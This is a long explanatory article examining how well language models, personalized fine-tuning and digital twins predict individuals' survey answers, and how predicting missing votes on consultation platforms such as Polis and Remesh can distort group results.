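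A language model could have learned some of these connections from text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs*, tested this with Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023. They told it one opinion, such as a positive or negative view of gun control, and asked it about 20 other political topics. They compared the probabilities it gave each answer with the answers of survey participants who held that opinion. This tests predictions for groups of people who share an opinion, so a good score wouldn't show that the model can predict how members of a group differ.

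Their similarity score is based on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has three ordered options. People choose them 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and the model predicts 20, 30 and 50 percent. Matching the real answers requires moving 30 percent of the probability two steps, a distance of 0.6. Dividing by the largest possible distance, 2, gives 0.3, and subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.7.

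The average similarity between the model's answers and people's answers across the study's ten cases was 0.36 when the prompt included no known opinion and 0.41 when it did. For people with a negative opinion on climate change, including that opinion lowered the similarity from 0.40 to 0.38, although Zhang and colleagues write that prompting brought the model closer to people's answers in all circumstances.

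They also trained Llama-2 to argue for the known opinion. The model wrote several replies, a second model ranked them by how well they expressed that opinion, and Llama-2 was then trained on the best ones. This raised the average similarity on the other topics to 0.53. Because the training didn't include those topics, Zhang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the model had already learned which opinions go together. But the training might also have helped by, for example, making the model's answers less lopsided on every topic.

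There are reasons to doubt the scores. Under the study's formula, a model that gave every option the same probability would always score at least 0.5, because its average distance from people's answers would be at most half the maximum, even if everyone chose an option at one end of the scale. Nine of the ten scores for prompting are below 0.5. Either Llama-2 did worse than assigning equal probabilities would, or the researchers calculated the scores differently from their description. They also found that the option with the highest probability matched the model's written answer in only 69 of the 100 cases they checked.

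Given that mismatch, a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it has learned. *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, 2026) examined the numbers that models calculate internally before they answer, across 22 demographic groups and a wide range of topics. Estimates based on these numbers matched people's answers 52 to 66 percent better than the models' outputs did. The method was competitive with training the whole model on opinion data and needed nearly 300 times less computing.

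Jahanparast and colleagues found that a language model's knowledge of opinions emerges in its middle layers. They traced the discrepancy between this knowledge and the model's answers to the final step, which converts the internal numbers into probabilities for possible words. They also identified internal features associated with particular groups. Changing these features moved the model's answers toward or away from the group's, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features affect the answers.

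The finding fits Kim and Lee's approach, which also learns to predict survey answers from a language model's internal numbers. The finding may help explain how a small model from 2023 could compete with GPT-4o at predicting answers to unasked questions. But knowing how a demographic group tends to answer is far from enough to predict how one of its members would.

### A separate correction for each person

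Kim and Lee reduced every answer to one of two options, which makes prediction easier. Someone who "neither agrees nor disagrees", for example, usually counted as not agreeing. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model the harder task of choosing among a question's original options. Li, Jin and colleagues also gave each person a separate set of corrections to the model, while trying to avoid learning far too many numbers from a few answers.

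Their method begins by training one correction on everybody's answers. It then breaks this correction down into, for example, 64 directions. Each direction responds to a certain pattern in the model's processing and changes the result by a certain amount. Everyone shares the directions, and a small personal table adjusts how strong they are and how they combine. Leaving out scaling factors, the formula for one of the model's tables of weights is

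$$W_u = W_0 + U(\Sigma + C_u)V^{\top} + \alpha_u\beta_u^{\top}$$

Here *W*₀ is the original table, *U* and *V* contain the shared directions, Σ contains their usual strengths, and *C* is the adjustment for user *u*. The last term allows a small personal change outside those directions.

For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, a separate correction of this kind would need 524,288 numbers per person. The personal adjustment *C* needs 4,096, or 2,048 in a compressed version called Aplaud+, and the last term adds 8,192. Both versions still need far more numbers than the 20 to 40 answers available from each person. However, the personal adjustment starts at zero, so each person's model begins as the shared one and changes only as much as needed to fit their answers.

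Li and colleagues tested the method on four Pew Research Center surveys and the General Social Survey. The table shows the share of correct predictions with Mistral-7B as the underlying model. The "shared model" column gives the best result from five ways of training one model for everyone. GPT-5 received no further training, but its prompt included the person's five most relevant answers.

| Survey | Shared model | GPT-5 with five answers | Separate corrections | Aplaud+ |
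|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 65.9% | 63.8% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Trust in science | 74.5% | 70.0% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
| Family and relationships | 60.1% | 61.7% | 63.7% | 65.4% |
| Economic inequality | 47.1% | 52.1% | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| General Social Survey | 56.5% | 51.1% | 43.2% | 46.1% |

On the Pew surveys, Aplaud+ was three to five points more accurate than the best shared model. Some of this improvement came from people with less common opinions. Li and colleagues also report the macro-F1 score, which gives every answer option equal weight, so a model that ignores rare answers scores badly. On trust in science, the best shared model scored 0.52 and Aplaud+ scored 0.72.

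Personal corrections don't reliably improve predictions, however. On the General Social Survey, a shared model without them scored ten points higher than Aplaud+, and GPT-5 scored five points higher. That survey covers a much wider range of subjects than a Pew survey about one theme, so a person's few answers may be less relevant to the next question. The results also depended heavily on the underlying model. With Llama-2 instead of Mistral, Aplaud+ got only 39.7 percent right, and no shared model got more than 39.1 percent.

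GPT-5's results suggest that the relevance of the known answers matters. With only a profile of the person, it predicted 53.9 percent of answers correctly on the gender and leadership survey. Adding the five relevant answers raised this by ten percentage points, and they helped on the other four surveys too. In Kim and Lee's test, ten random answers barely helped GPT-4o, although the two tests used different models, questions and answer formats.

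The main results for Aplaud include no comparison with collaborative filtering or with always choosing the most common answer, so we can't tell how much of the 78.6 percent on trust in science reflects knowledge of individuals.

### Whose answers are hardest to predict

Average scores also hide differences between groups. Kim and Lee's model was less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, for racial minorities and for political independents. The table compares the model's AUC for skipped answers with that of matrix factorization.

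| Group | Full model | Matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.853 | 0.839 |
| Highest income fifth | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Lowest income fifth | 0.855 | 0.842 |
| White | 0.872 | 0.860 |
| Black | 0.854 | 0.843 |
| Other races | 0.849 | 0.838 |
| Strong Republicans | 0.876 | 0.863 |
| Strong Democrats | 0.868 | 0.856 |
| Independents | 0.860 | 0.849 |

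Given one "yes" and one "no" answer from people with graduate degrees, the model wrongly rates the "no" as the more likely "yes" 11.2 percent of the time. For people who didn't finish high school, it does so 14.7 percent of the time, nearly a third more often. In predictions for missing years, the education gap persisted when Kim and Lee accounted for income, race, party and other characteristics.

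Matrix factorization uses no text but has almost the same gaps as the language models, so the gaps are probably not mainly due to some groups having written less of the models' training text. Kim and Lee conclude that the gaps probably reflect differences in how closely people's opinions on different questions are connected. This fits Converse's argument that the opinions of people who follow politics closely form more orderly patterns. Black respondents make up only about 14 percent of each year's sample, which may also make patterns specific to them harder to learn.

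The comparison doesn't completely rule out language models as a cause of the gaps. Matrix factorization can't predict answers to unasked questions, so it can't show what causes the gaps there, and those predictions rely most on what the language model learned from text. Another possible cause is that some groups answer less consistently. The General Social Survey data in this study can't show whether this is the case, because most respondents took part only once.

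The gaps between countries could be wider still. All the survey results in Kim and Lee's study and in *Aplaud* come from the United States. Kim and Lee cite research in which language models' own answers to the World Values Survey were closest to those of people in Western countries, especially the United States. A model's background knowledge might therefore be less useful for predicting opinions elsewhere, though Kim and Lee haven't tested this.

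Predictions that are right on average for a group may still make its members look too much alike. Kim and Lee's model reproduced the differences between groups well, particularly between people with different political views or levels of education. But within most groups, its predictions varied less than the real answers did.

Some of this follows from how the researchers made the comparison. They converted each predicted probability into a "yes" if it was above 0.5 and a "no" otherwise. Suppose 70 percent of a group supports a policy, and the model has no information that distinguishes supporters from opponents. Its best prediction is a 70 percent chance of support for everyone. After the conversion, everyone appears to support the policy, including the 30 percent who oppose it.

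A researcher could avoid this by drawing each person's answer at random, with a 70 percent chance of "yes". The predictions would then include about the right number of opponents, but often the wrong people. Only 58 percent of individual predictions would be correct (0.7² + 0.3²), down from 70 percent. So the most accurate predictions for individuals can give a false picture of the group, and correcting that picture makes the individual predictions less accurate.

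## Does a model given hundreds of a person's answers capture that person?

If a model makes the members of a group look too much alike, an obvious remedy is to tell it more about each of them. Digital twins take this furthest, with prompts that can hold a long interview or hundreds of a person's answers.

Park and colleagues built the best-known twins from two-hour interviews. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on the original 2024 version of the study, reports that the twins replicated people's answers on the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park compares this to a good friend or a therapist predicting how someone would answer.

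The 85 percent is a normalized accuracy, and demographic details alone can produce most of it. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites figures from a later revision, in which the interview twins scored 83 percent and twins with only demographic details scored 74 percent. The same calculation gives 87 and 76 percent for the latest version, which uses a newer language model. The interview therefore added about 9 points in one version and 11 in the other.

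Much of that gain doesn't require two hours of conversation. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 percent of each transcript, the share of correct answers fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7 percent, so the facts people mentioned seem to matter more than how they talked. Even after the researchers removed duplicate questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

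### A dataset that other researchers can test

The interviews are private, so outsiders can't easily use them to build and test twins. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset made for this purpose. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions, which took each person almost two and a half hours on average. More than half of the questions come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, reasoning ability, financial decisions and well-known psychology experiments.

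Toubia and colleagues gave most of these answers to a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it predict the rest, which came from the experiments and a study of what people would buy at various prices. The twins' distance-based accuracy was 71.7 percent. The participants scored 81.7 percent when they repeated the tasks at least two weeks later, so the twins' normalized accuracy was 88 percent. The method made little difference, as a dozen combinations of model and prompt, including one with extra training, all scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent.

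But random guessing scored 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of the participants' own consistency score. The twins closed just over half of the gap between random guessing and that score. The study did not test a model given only demographic details, or one given no information about the person.

### The same people in 19 new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made those comparisons in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, which included several of the dataset's creators, invited the same participants to 19 new studies, and 1,784 did at least one. The topics included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and fairness. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing a person was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They then had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions as each participant, with that person's earlier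 answers in the prompt.

| Information about the person | Distance-based accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the demographic details given to the model raised its accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. A model given no information about the person was only 0.014 less accurate than one given both.

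These results fit the earlier ones from the same dataset. The twins beat random guessing by 12.5 percentage points in the first study and by 11.9 points in the new ones. Unlike the first study, the new ones also tested a model without personal data, and it achieved most of the same advantage over random guessing.

The full twins had a clearly higher correlation, so the additional answers helped the model predict who would score higher than others. (The model without personal data has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.) Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel they lack control as 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both, and a full twin predicts 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but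 only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.197 is still low. Its square is about 0.04, so for a typical outcome the twins' answers would account for roughly 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' average answer was also inaccurate, differing from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. By the researchers' rough calculation, a survey of ten people would give a slightly better estimate.

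Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, as well as a GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the dataset. None beat the ordinary GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to 0.232 when they removed the randomness from its answers. A summary of each person worked about as well as the full record, at about a tenth of the length.

The main limit on accuracy may be the information in people's answers. For 106 of the outcomes, the researchers trained decision trees on the same personal data, plus 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted, which the twins were not given. The correlation between the trees' predictions and people's actual answers still stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and money apparently reveal little about what someone will think of a hiring algorithm, whichever method is used. Some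 of the unexplained variation probably also comes from people answering inconsistently.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors. They had not planned these analyses in detail beforehand, so the five distortions they describe are less firmly established than the main results.

The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins are too similar to one another. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On scales converted to run from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.175 from the answer the model gave with no personal data, but 0.252 from the real person's answer.

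As with Kim and Lee's results, predictions with little variation can fit individuals well and still hide much of a group's disagreement. The distances are also weaker evidence than they look, because real answers contain random variation that no prediction can match. Two predictions from one model will therefore tend to be closer to each other than to a person's real answers.

There is similar evidence that the twins' answers reflect stereotypes. Full twins were only 0.132 away from twins given just the person's demographics, closer than they were to either the person or the model without personal data. Some closeness is inevitable because the full prompt includes the same demographic details. The stronger evidence is that adding the person's other answers barely improved accuracy, although it did improve the correlation, so those answers did affect the model's predictions.

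Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Kim and Lee found similar gaps for education and income, but their model did better with strong partisans than with independents. The measure might explain this difference, because a distance-based score favors people who choose the middle of a scale, where they can never be very far from a twin's answer.

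The twins' opinions also leaned in particular directions. Compared with the people they represented, they were more likely to say that others are fair and trustworthy, more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare and more supportive of regulating fees and surcharges. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. They gave lower creativity ratings to ideas labeled as human-generated. The gap can be large on divisive issues. In the original dataset, about 45 percent of participants supported increased deportations, while Toubia and colleagues found that 74 percent of the twins opposed them.

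The last distortion is excess rationality, which includes knowing too much. In one of the original experiments, an irrelevant number influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. Another tested whether people would accept a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death to avoid a flu that kills 10 percent of patients. About 45 percent of participants refused, compared with 4 percent of twins.

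The mega-study shows that a company could easily miss this problem if it checked its twins only against classic experiments. People tend to stick with whatever option they get by default. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model was probably trained on text about the famous result, so it reproduced the published finding without behaving like people in general.

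Users also can't rely on intuition to spot where twins go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for both humans and twins. The real effect on humans was within the margin of error of their predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins was within it in only two.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

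Park and colleagues found that rich data improved predictions by 9 to 12 points over demographics, while Peng and colleagues found almost no improvement. The results seem to conflict partly because the studies used different measures. The original interview study reported high correlations across questions, while the mega-study measured correlations across people, where high values are harder to achieve.

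That can't be the whole explanation. For twins built from both interviews and surveys, the latest version of the interview study reports a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers, apparently calculated across people. The statistical method estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes instead of recorded answers. This tends to give higher values than an ordinary correlation, but hardly enough to raise 0.2 to 0.64.

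It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the data come from an interview or a questionnaire. In the interview study, twins with only survey answers got 69.3 percent of the questions right, almost exactly the same as those with only interviews. Interviews don't guarantee accurate predictions about new material either. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work and built twins to judge ideas for new AI products. They describe the twins as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning the answers were plausible for the group but did not match the individuals.

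How closely the known information relates to the questions probably matters more. The interviews covered people's families, work, health and politics, which are also subjects of the General Social Survey. A participant's other survey answers are even more closely related to the answers being predicted. In the mega-study, the model had to use personality scores and puzzle results to predict opinions about unfamiliar articles, products and technologies. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting to predict answers about exercise.

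The two-hour interviews, in which people described their values, improved predictions of their survey answers. They did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games, such as how much of a small sum a person would share with a stranger.

### The best case for twins

In the latest version of their interview study, Park and colleagues also respond directly to the mega-study. They took eight distortions from earlier research and measured how much better twins given interviews and surveys did than twins given only demographics. The table below shows some of the results.

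| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
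| Bias towards rational choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The second and third rows support the earlier worry that language models would make ordinary people's opinions too orderly. A model that knows only someone's demographics produces attitudes that are three times as closely connected as real ones. Richer data remove more than half of the excess. The fourth row is a bigger problem for researchers who want to plan experiments with twins, because an effect that looks five times too large would lead them to recruit far too few people. The twins did correctly indicate which experiments had larger effects (a correlation of 0.92), but there were only five experiments.

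On the survey questions, the twins also passed the test of individuality that those in the mega-study had failed. For 200 participants, the researchers compared each twin's answers with the real person's and with those of a generic simulation given no personal information. Twins given only demographics matched the generic answers 75 percent of the time and the person's 61 percent of the time. Twins given interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64 percent of the time and the person's 73 percent. They also matched the person slightly more often than they matched a prediction from demographics, and they showed almost no political lean.

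Accuracy gaps between groups also shrank. Across education levels, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7, less than the difference in how consistently those groups answered the questions.

Twins also have the advantage of needing no answers to the new question. Even in the mega-study, their predictions correlated with people's answers as strongly as those of decision trees trained on about 180 participants. A researcher could therefore get a rough idea of who is likely to favor a proposal before running any survey. The advantage is smaller for predicting exact answers, where the trees needed only about 75 participants to match the twins.

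Training a model on other people's answers helps when researchers have them. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. The trained model predicted 75.2 percent of survey answers correctly and further reduced most of the distortions. The same training with only demographics reached 62.2 percent, so the higher accuracy depended on the more detailed personal information.

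These are good results for attitudes on familiar subjects, but they don't overturn the mega-study's finding about new ones. The researchers had not planned the distortion tests when they registered the study. Three of them have cofounded Simile, a company that simulates human behavior, one holds shares in it, and another cofounded a similar company. They collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but made the later revisions afterwards.

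### Tests with other models and other data

The strongest new evidence in the twins' favor comes from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running survey that wasn't designed for building twins and has more than 900 questions and answers per person from 2023 alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 participants with three open-weight models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, and tested the twins on 183 held-out questions.

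Gemma 4 had the best distance-based accuracy, 78.8 percent, and Qwen 3 had the best correlation across people, 0.59. That correlation is three times the one in the mega-study, on the same kind of measure. The likely reason is again that the panel's questions are closely related. They cover employment, family, household equipment and similar matters, where one answer can almost determine another.

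The study also compared ways of building a twin. Giving the model a person's past answers as a raw dialogue was more accurate than having it read a written portrait of the person. Having the model reason before it answered improved the correlation but not the accuracy. More information helped, but with diminishing returns. The three quarters of questions on which people's answers varied most provided most of the benefit.

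Newer models have brought less progress on Twin-2K-500. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated its main test with six models: three versions of DeepSeek, including V4-Flash, plus Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 Max and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Their accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, and the best was about as accurate as the original twins. Most correlations across people were below 0.3, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers might produce.

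The models differed more in how well they reproduced the 16 classic experiments. Gemma 4 showed 5 of the effects found in people, while DeepSeek V4-Flash showed 11. Some forms of excess rationality may therefore depend on the model. Others persisted. At most 9.4 percent of twins refused the risky vaccine in every model for which the researchers report the figure.

Zhang and Ma also examined whether a twin's personality score means the same thing as a person's. A personality test combines several questions, some of which reflect the underlying trait more strongly than others. In one of their tests, more than half of the questions differed between people and twins in how strongly they reflected the trait, and the link was often stronger in twins. A twin and a person could therefore get the same score from different patterns of answers. When the researchers adjusted the twins' answers to have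 the same overall distribution as people's, the correlations with individuals got worse, so twins can look realistic as a group without accurately representing individuals.

In that study, the amount of information mattered less than its relevance. Answers to a subset of questions closely related to the traits predicted personality nearly as well as everything the researchers knew about the person.

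At the other extreme, a model may have only what someone happened to write online. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked each model to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts averaged only 867 words per person, and the models (GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) are all old or small by current standards. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could do with a long interview.

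Di Cursi and colleagues' results show that a model can have a low average error without distinguishing well between people. When GPT-4 predicted openness to new experiences from people's posts, its average error was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemma and Llama had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open quarter, so it was mostly predicting that people are open. Across the study, models did better with typical people than with those with unusually high or low scores, and more text did not reliably help.

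### Simulated respondents as a product

Companies already sell simulated respondents, mainly for market research. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, and Peng and colleagues cite a report that a competitor, Aaru, had reached a headline valuation of $1 billion. Simulated respondents appeal largely because surveying real people is expensive. AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people. Some pollsters have refused to use simulated respondents. Pew Research Center (2026) states that it does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, though it has experimented with the method for its own learning. Its reason is that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views, which would still apply if the models improved.

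## What happens to a group's verdict when missing votes are predicted?

In online consultations on platforms such as Polis and Remesh, participants vote on one another's statements. Once thousands of people take part, nobody can vote on every statement, so there is a practical reason to predict the missing votes. In the 22-language consultation about the future of Europe, people cast only 0.4 percent of the possible votes.

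Platforms fill in missing votes because a statement may have only a handful of votes from each age group or party, and because counting votes can't show whether two participants who voted on different statements agree with each other. The filled-in votes can affect which statements look popular and which camps appear to exist.

### How Polis and Remesh fill the gaps

Polis dates from 2014, and Taiwan used it to gather opinions on regulating Uber. According to Lequeu and colleagues, Polis replaces each missing vote with the mean of the votes on that statement. It then places each person on a map whose axes are the few directions along which people's votes differ most, and groups people who are close together.

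Filling missing votes with the mean, with no further adjustment, moves people who voted little towards the center of the map. Suppose 20 statements each divide participants evenly. If support counts as 1 and opposition as −1, the mean vote on each statement is 0, so each missing vote is filled with 0. Omar and Petra agree about everything, and Rosa and Sven take the opposite view on every statement. Omar and Rosa vote on all 20 statements, but Petra and Sven vote on only four. A person's position is the average of their 20 entries, where a vote that matches Omar's view counts as 1 and a vote against it counts as −1. This puts Omar at 1, Petra at 0.2, Sven at −0.2 and Rosa at −1, even though Petra agrees with Omar about everything and Sven agrees with Rosa.

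| Person | Votes cast | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 20 | 1.0 |
| Petra | 4 | 0.2 |
| Sven | 4 | −0.2 |
| Rosa | 20 | −1.0 |

Petra ends up closer to Sven, who shares none of her opinions, than to Omar, who shares all of them (0.4 away versus 0.8). Software that groups people by position could easily put Petra and Sven in a "moderate" camp whose members share only the fact that they left early. A platform can compensate by moving people with few votes outward from the center. Multiplying Petra's position by five would put her next to Omar, but it would also magnify the influence of whichever four statements she happened to see.

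Replacing each missing vote with the average of the votes cast on that statement leaves the statement's approval rate unchanged. If 70 of the 100 people who voted on a statement support it, and each of the 900 missing votes counts as 0.7 of a vote in support, approval is still 70 percent.

Remesh predicts each missing vote separately, using STUMP's combination of text and latent factors. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives the reported accuracy as 75 to 80 percent. Organizers see the estimated support for each response, both overall and within groups such as women, religious people or people under 34.

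*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes trials to draw up rules for AI assistants. The organizers ranked each response by its estimated support in the group that liked it least. This is a form of "bridging", which favors statements that appeal across divides. A response with 30 percent support among Democrats and 35 percent among Republicans would rank above one with 80 and 10 percent. Because the ranking depends on the least favorable group, an error in estimating that one group's support is enough to move a response far up or down.

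### How accurate predictions can change the result

Lequeu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a case in which a model predicts 75 percent of the held-out votes correctly, yet a statement's approval falls from 80 to 40 percent. This can happen with just five participants, four of whom support the statement. If the model gets six of the consultation's eight missing votes right, but both mistakes turn supporters of this statement into opponents, only two of the five still appear to support it. If the two mispredicted participants are also the only young ones, young people's approval drops from 100 percent to zero.

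Had the two mistakes gone in opposite directions, approval would not have changed at all. Accuracy depends on the total number of mistakes, but approval depends on the difference between the two kinds:

$$\text{change in approval} = \frac{\text{opponents counted as supporters} - \text{supporters counted as opponents}}{\text{number of participants}}$$

A model can therefore predict individual votes better than another model but estimate approval worse. The next table compares three invented models that predict the votes of 80 supporters and 20 opponents.

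| Supporters predicted correctly | Opponents predicted correctly | Share correct | Balanced accuracy | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 50% | 100% |

The model in the first row has the best balanced accuracy because it is equally good at recognizing supporters and opponents. But supporters outnumber opponents four to one, so it misclassifies four times as many of them, which makes a popular statement look more controversial than it is. In the last row, voters appear unanimous on a disputed statement.

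Lequeu and colleagues call these failures artificial conflict and artificial consensus, drawing on later work by Revel and Pénigaud. Neither is obviously safer, since artificial conflict can make organizers drop a proposal most people would accept, and artificial consensus can hide a minority's objection. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes Revel and Pénigaud as saying that adversarial and unitary forms of democracy suit different contexts, so a platform shouldn't treat agreement as the correct outcome.

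Checking that a model is equally accurate for different groups doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Lequeu and colleagues, one group supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, and another group does the reverse. A model that predicts 50 percent support for both proposals in both groups is equally wrong about everyone, so it passes the check, but its predictions leave out the only disagreement in the consultation.

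### A test on 14 consultations

To measure such distortions, Lequeu and colleagues assembled seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, a civic technology platform. The following five show how much the consultations differ.

| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Share of possible votes cast | Votes per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 13% | 254 |
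| Campus protests (Remesh) | 309 | 1,020 | 2% | 6 |
| Taxation in Germany (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 62% | 648 |
| Healthcare in France (Make.org) | 25,058 | 1,331 | 0.7% | 170 |
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 0.4% | 204 |

The researchers kept only votes for or against. Each method they compared, from copying a person's vote on the closest statement to STUMP and the neural network, produced a complete matrix of yes and no votes. Besides checking individual predictions, they compared each matrix with the real votes in three ways.

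The approval test checks whether a statement's share of support in the completed matrix is plausible, given the votes people cast. For example, if 70 of 100 voters support a statement, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 78 percent. A method passes on that statement if the share of support in its completed matrix falls within the interval. Its score is the percentage of statements on which it passes.

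The second measure, which Lequeu and colleagues call consensus distortion, compares predicted and actual approval within each group, such as supporters of different parties. It uses the largest error for each statement,

$$\max_{\text{groups } c} \left| \text{predicted approval}_c - \text{actual approval}_c \right|$$

and averages these over the statements. Only three consultations had the necessary information about participants.

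The third measure concerns communities of people who vote alike. The researchers sorted participants who had cast at least ten votes into communities, first by their actual votes and then by the completed matrix. A score of 100 means the two sortings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

Accuracy was only weakly related to distortion. Across all combinations of method and consultation, differences in balanced accuracy accounted for 5 percent of the variation in approval scores, 13 percent of the variation in distortion between political groups, and 14 percent of the variation in community scores.

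| Method | Predicting individual votes | Preserving the overall picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Best | Fifth on approval and communities, sixth on groups |
| STUMP | Slightly lower | Much less distortion, the best compromise |
| Collaborative filtering | Good | Among the worst on most measures, but the best community score |
| Closest statement | Limited | Good on approval and groups, worst on communities |

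No method passed the approval test for more than 95 percent of statements in any consultation. Matrix factorization had the lowest average error for the worst-predicted group, at 21.7 percentage points. The best average community score was 22.9 out of 100. Giving the models more of each person's votes reduced the group errors but hardly changed the other two scores. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that current methods fall short of what a democratic process should accept.

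### Problems with the measures

That verdict may be right, but the numbers behind it are less clear than they look, partly because the approval test treats the people who voted on a statement as a random sample of all participants. In the earlier example, half of 1,000 people support a proposal, but supporters vote twice as often as opponents. The proposal receives 400 votes in favor and 200 against, so the interval runs from about 63 to 70 percent. A model that correctly inferred the other 400 opinions would fail the test because it would bring approval down to the true 50 percent, while a model that copied the voters' bias into its predictions would pass.

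A method can also pass this test easily without using any information about individual voters. Filling gaps with the mean, as Polis does, reproduces the observed approval exactly and would score 100 percent. Lequeu and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison, although it would have shown how uninformative a high score can be.

As in Kim and Lee's study, some of the failures may come from turning probabilities into votes. If each person has a 70 percent chance of supporting an option, everyone is counted as a supporter and the predicted vote is unanimous. Adding up the probabilities instead would keep approval at 70 percent.

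The researchers also chose each trained model's settings to maximize balanced accuracy. As with the invented models, this can favor equal error rates, which make popular statements look more disputed. A developer could instead choose settings to make the approval figures accurate, and might get much better figures from the same methods.

The group errors have a different weakness, which is that they are based on few votes. Lequeu and colleagues calculated them from the 15 percent of votes they had held out. In the consultation on campus protests, that is less than one vote per statement on average, even before people are divided into groups. When a group has only one held-out vote, its error is either 0 or 100 points. They averaged only over eligible statements, which probably had more held-out votes, but chance can still produce large errors.

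A model could be right 80 percent of the time, mistake supporters for opponents as often as the reverse, and have no bias for or against any group. With three groups and five held-out votes in each, its error for the worst-predicted group would still average about 26 points by chance. The German consultation on taxation had roughly 97 held-out votes per statement. If those were split evenly among three groups, this average error would be about 10 points.

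An error of 21.7 points could be largely noise, so it doesn't show that real approval rates in some group are off by that much. The comparison between methods is more informative because they all had the same shortage of votes, but a method that makes fewer mistakes will also have less noise. Subtracting the error expected from randomly scattered mistakes would show how much systematic distortion remains.

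The community score needs a similar comparison. People who each cast ten or twenty votes may fall into different communities only because they saw different statements. A score of 22.9 would be very good if communities computed from two random halves of the actual votes matched each other with a score of only 25, but very poor if they matched with a score of 80. Lequeu and colleagues don't report this figure in the main text.

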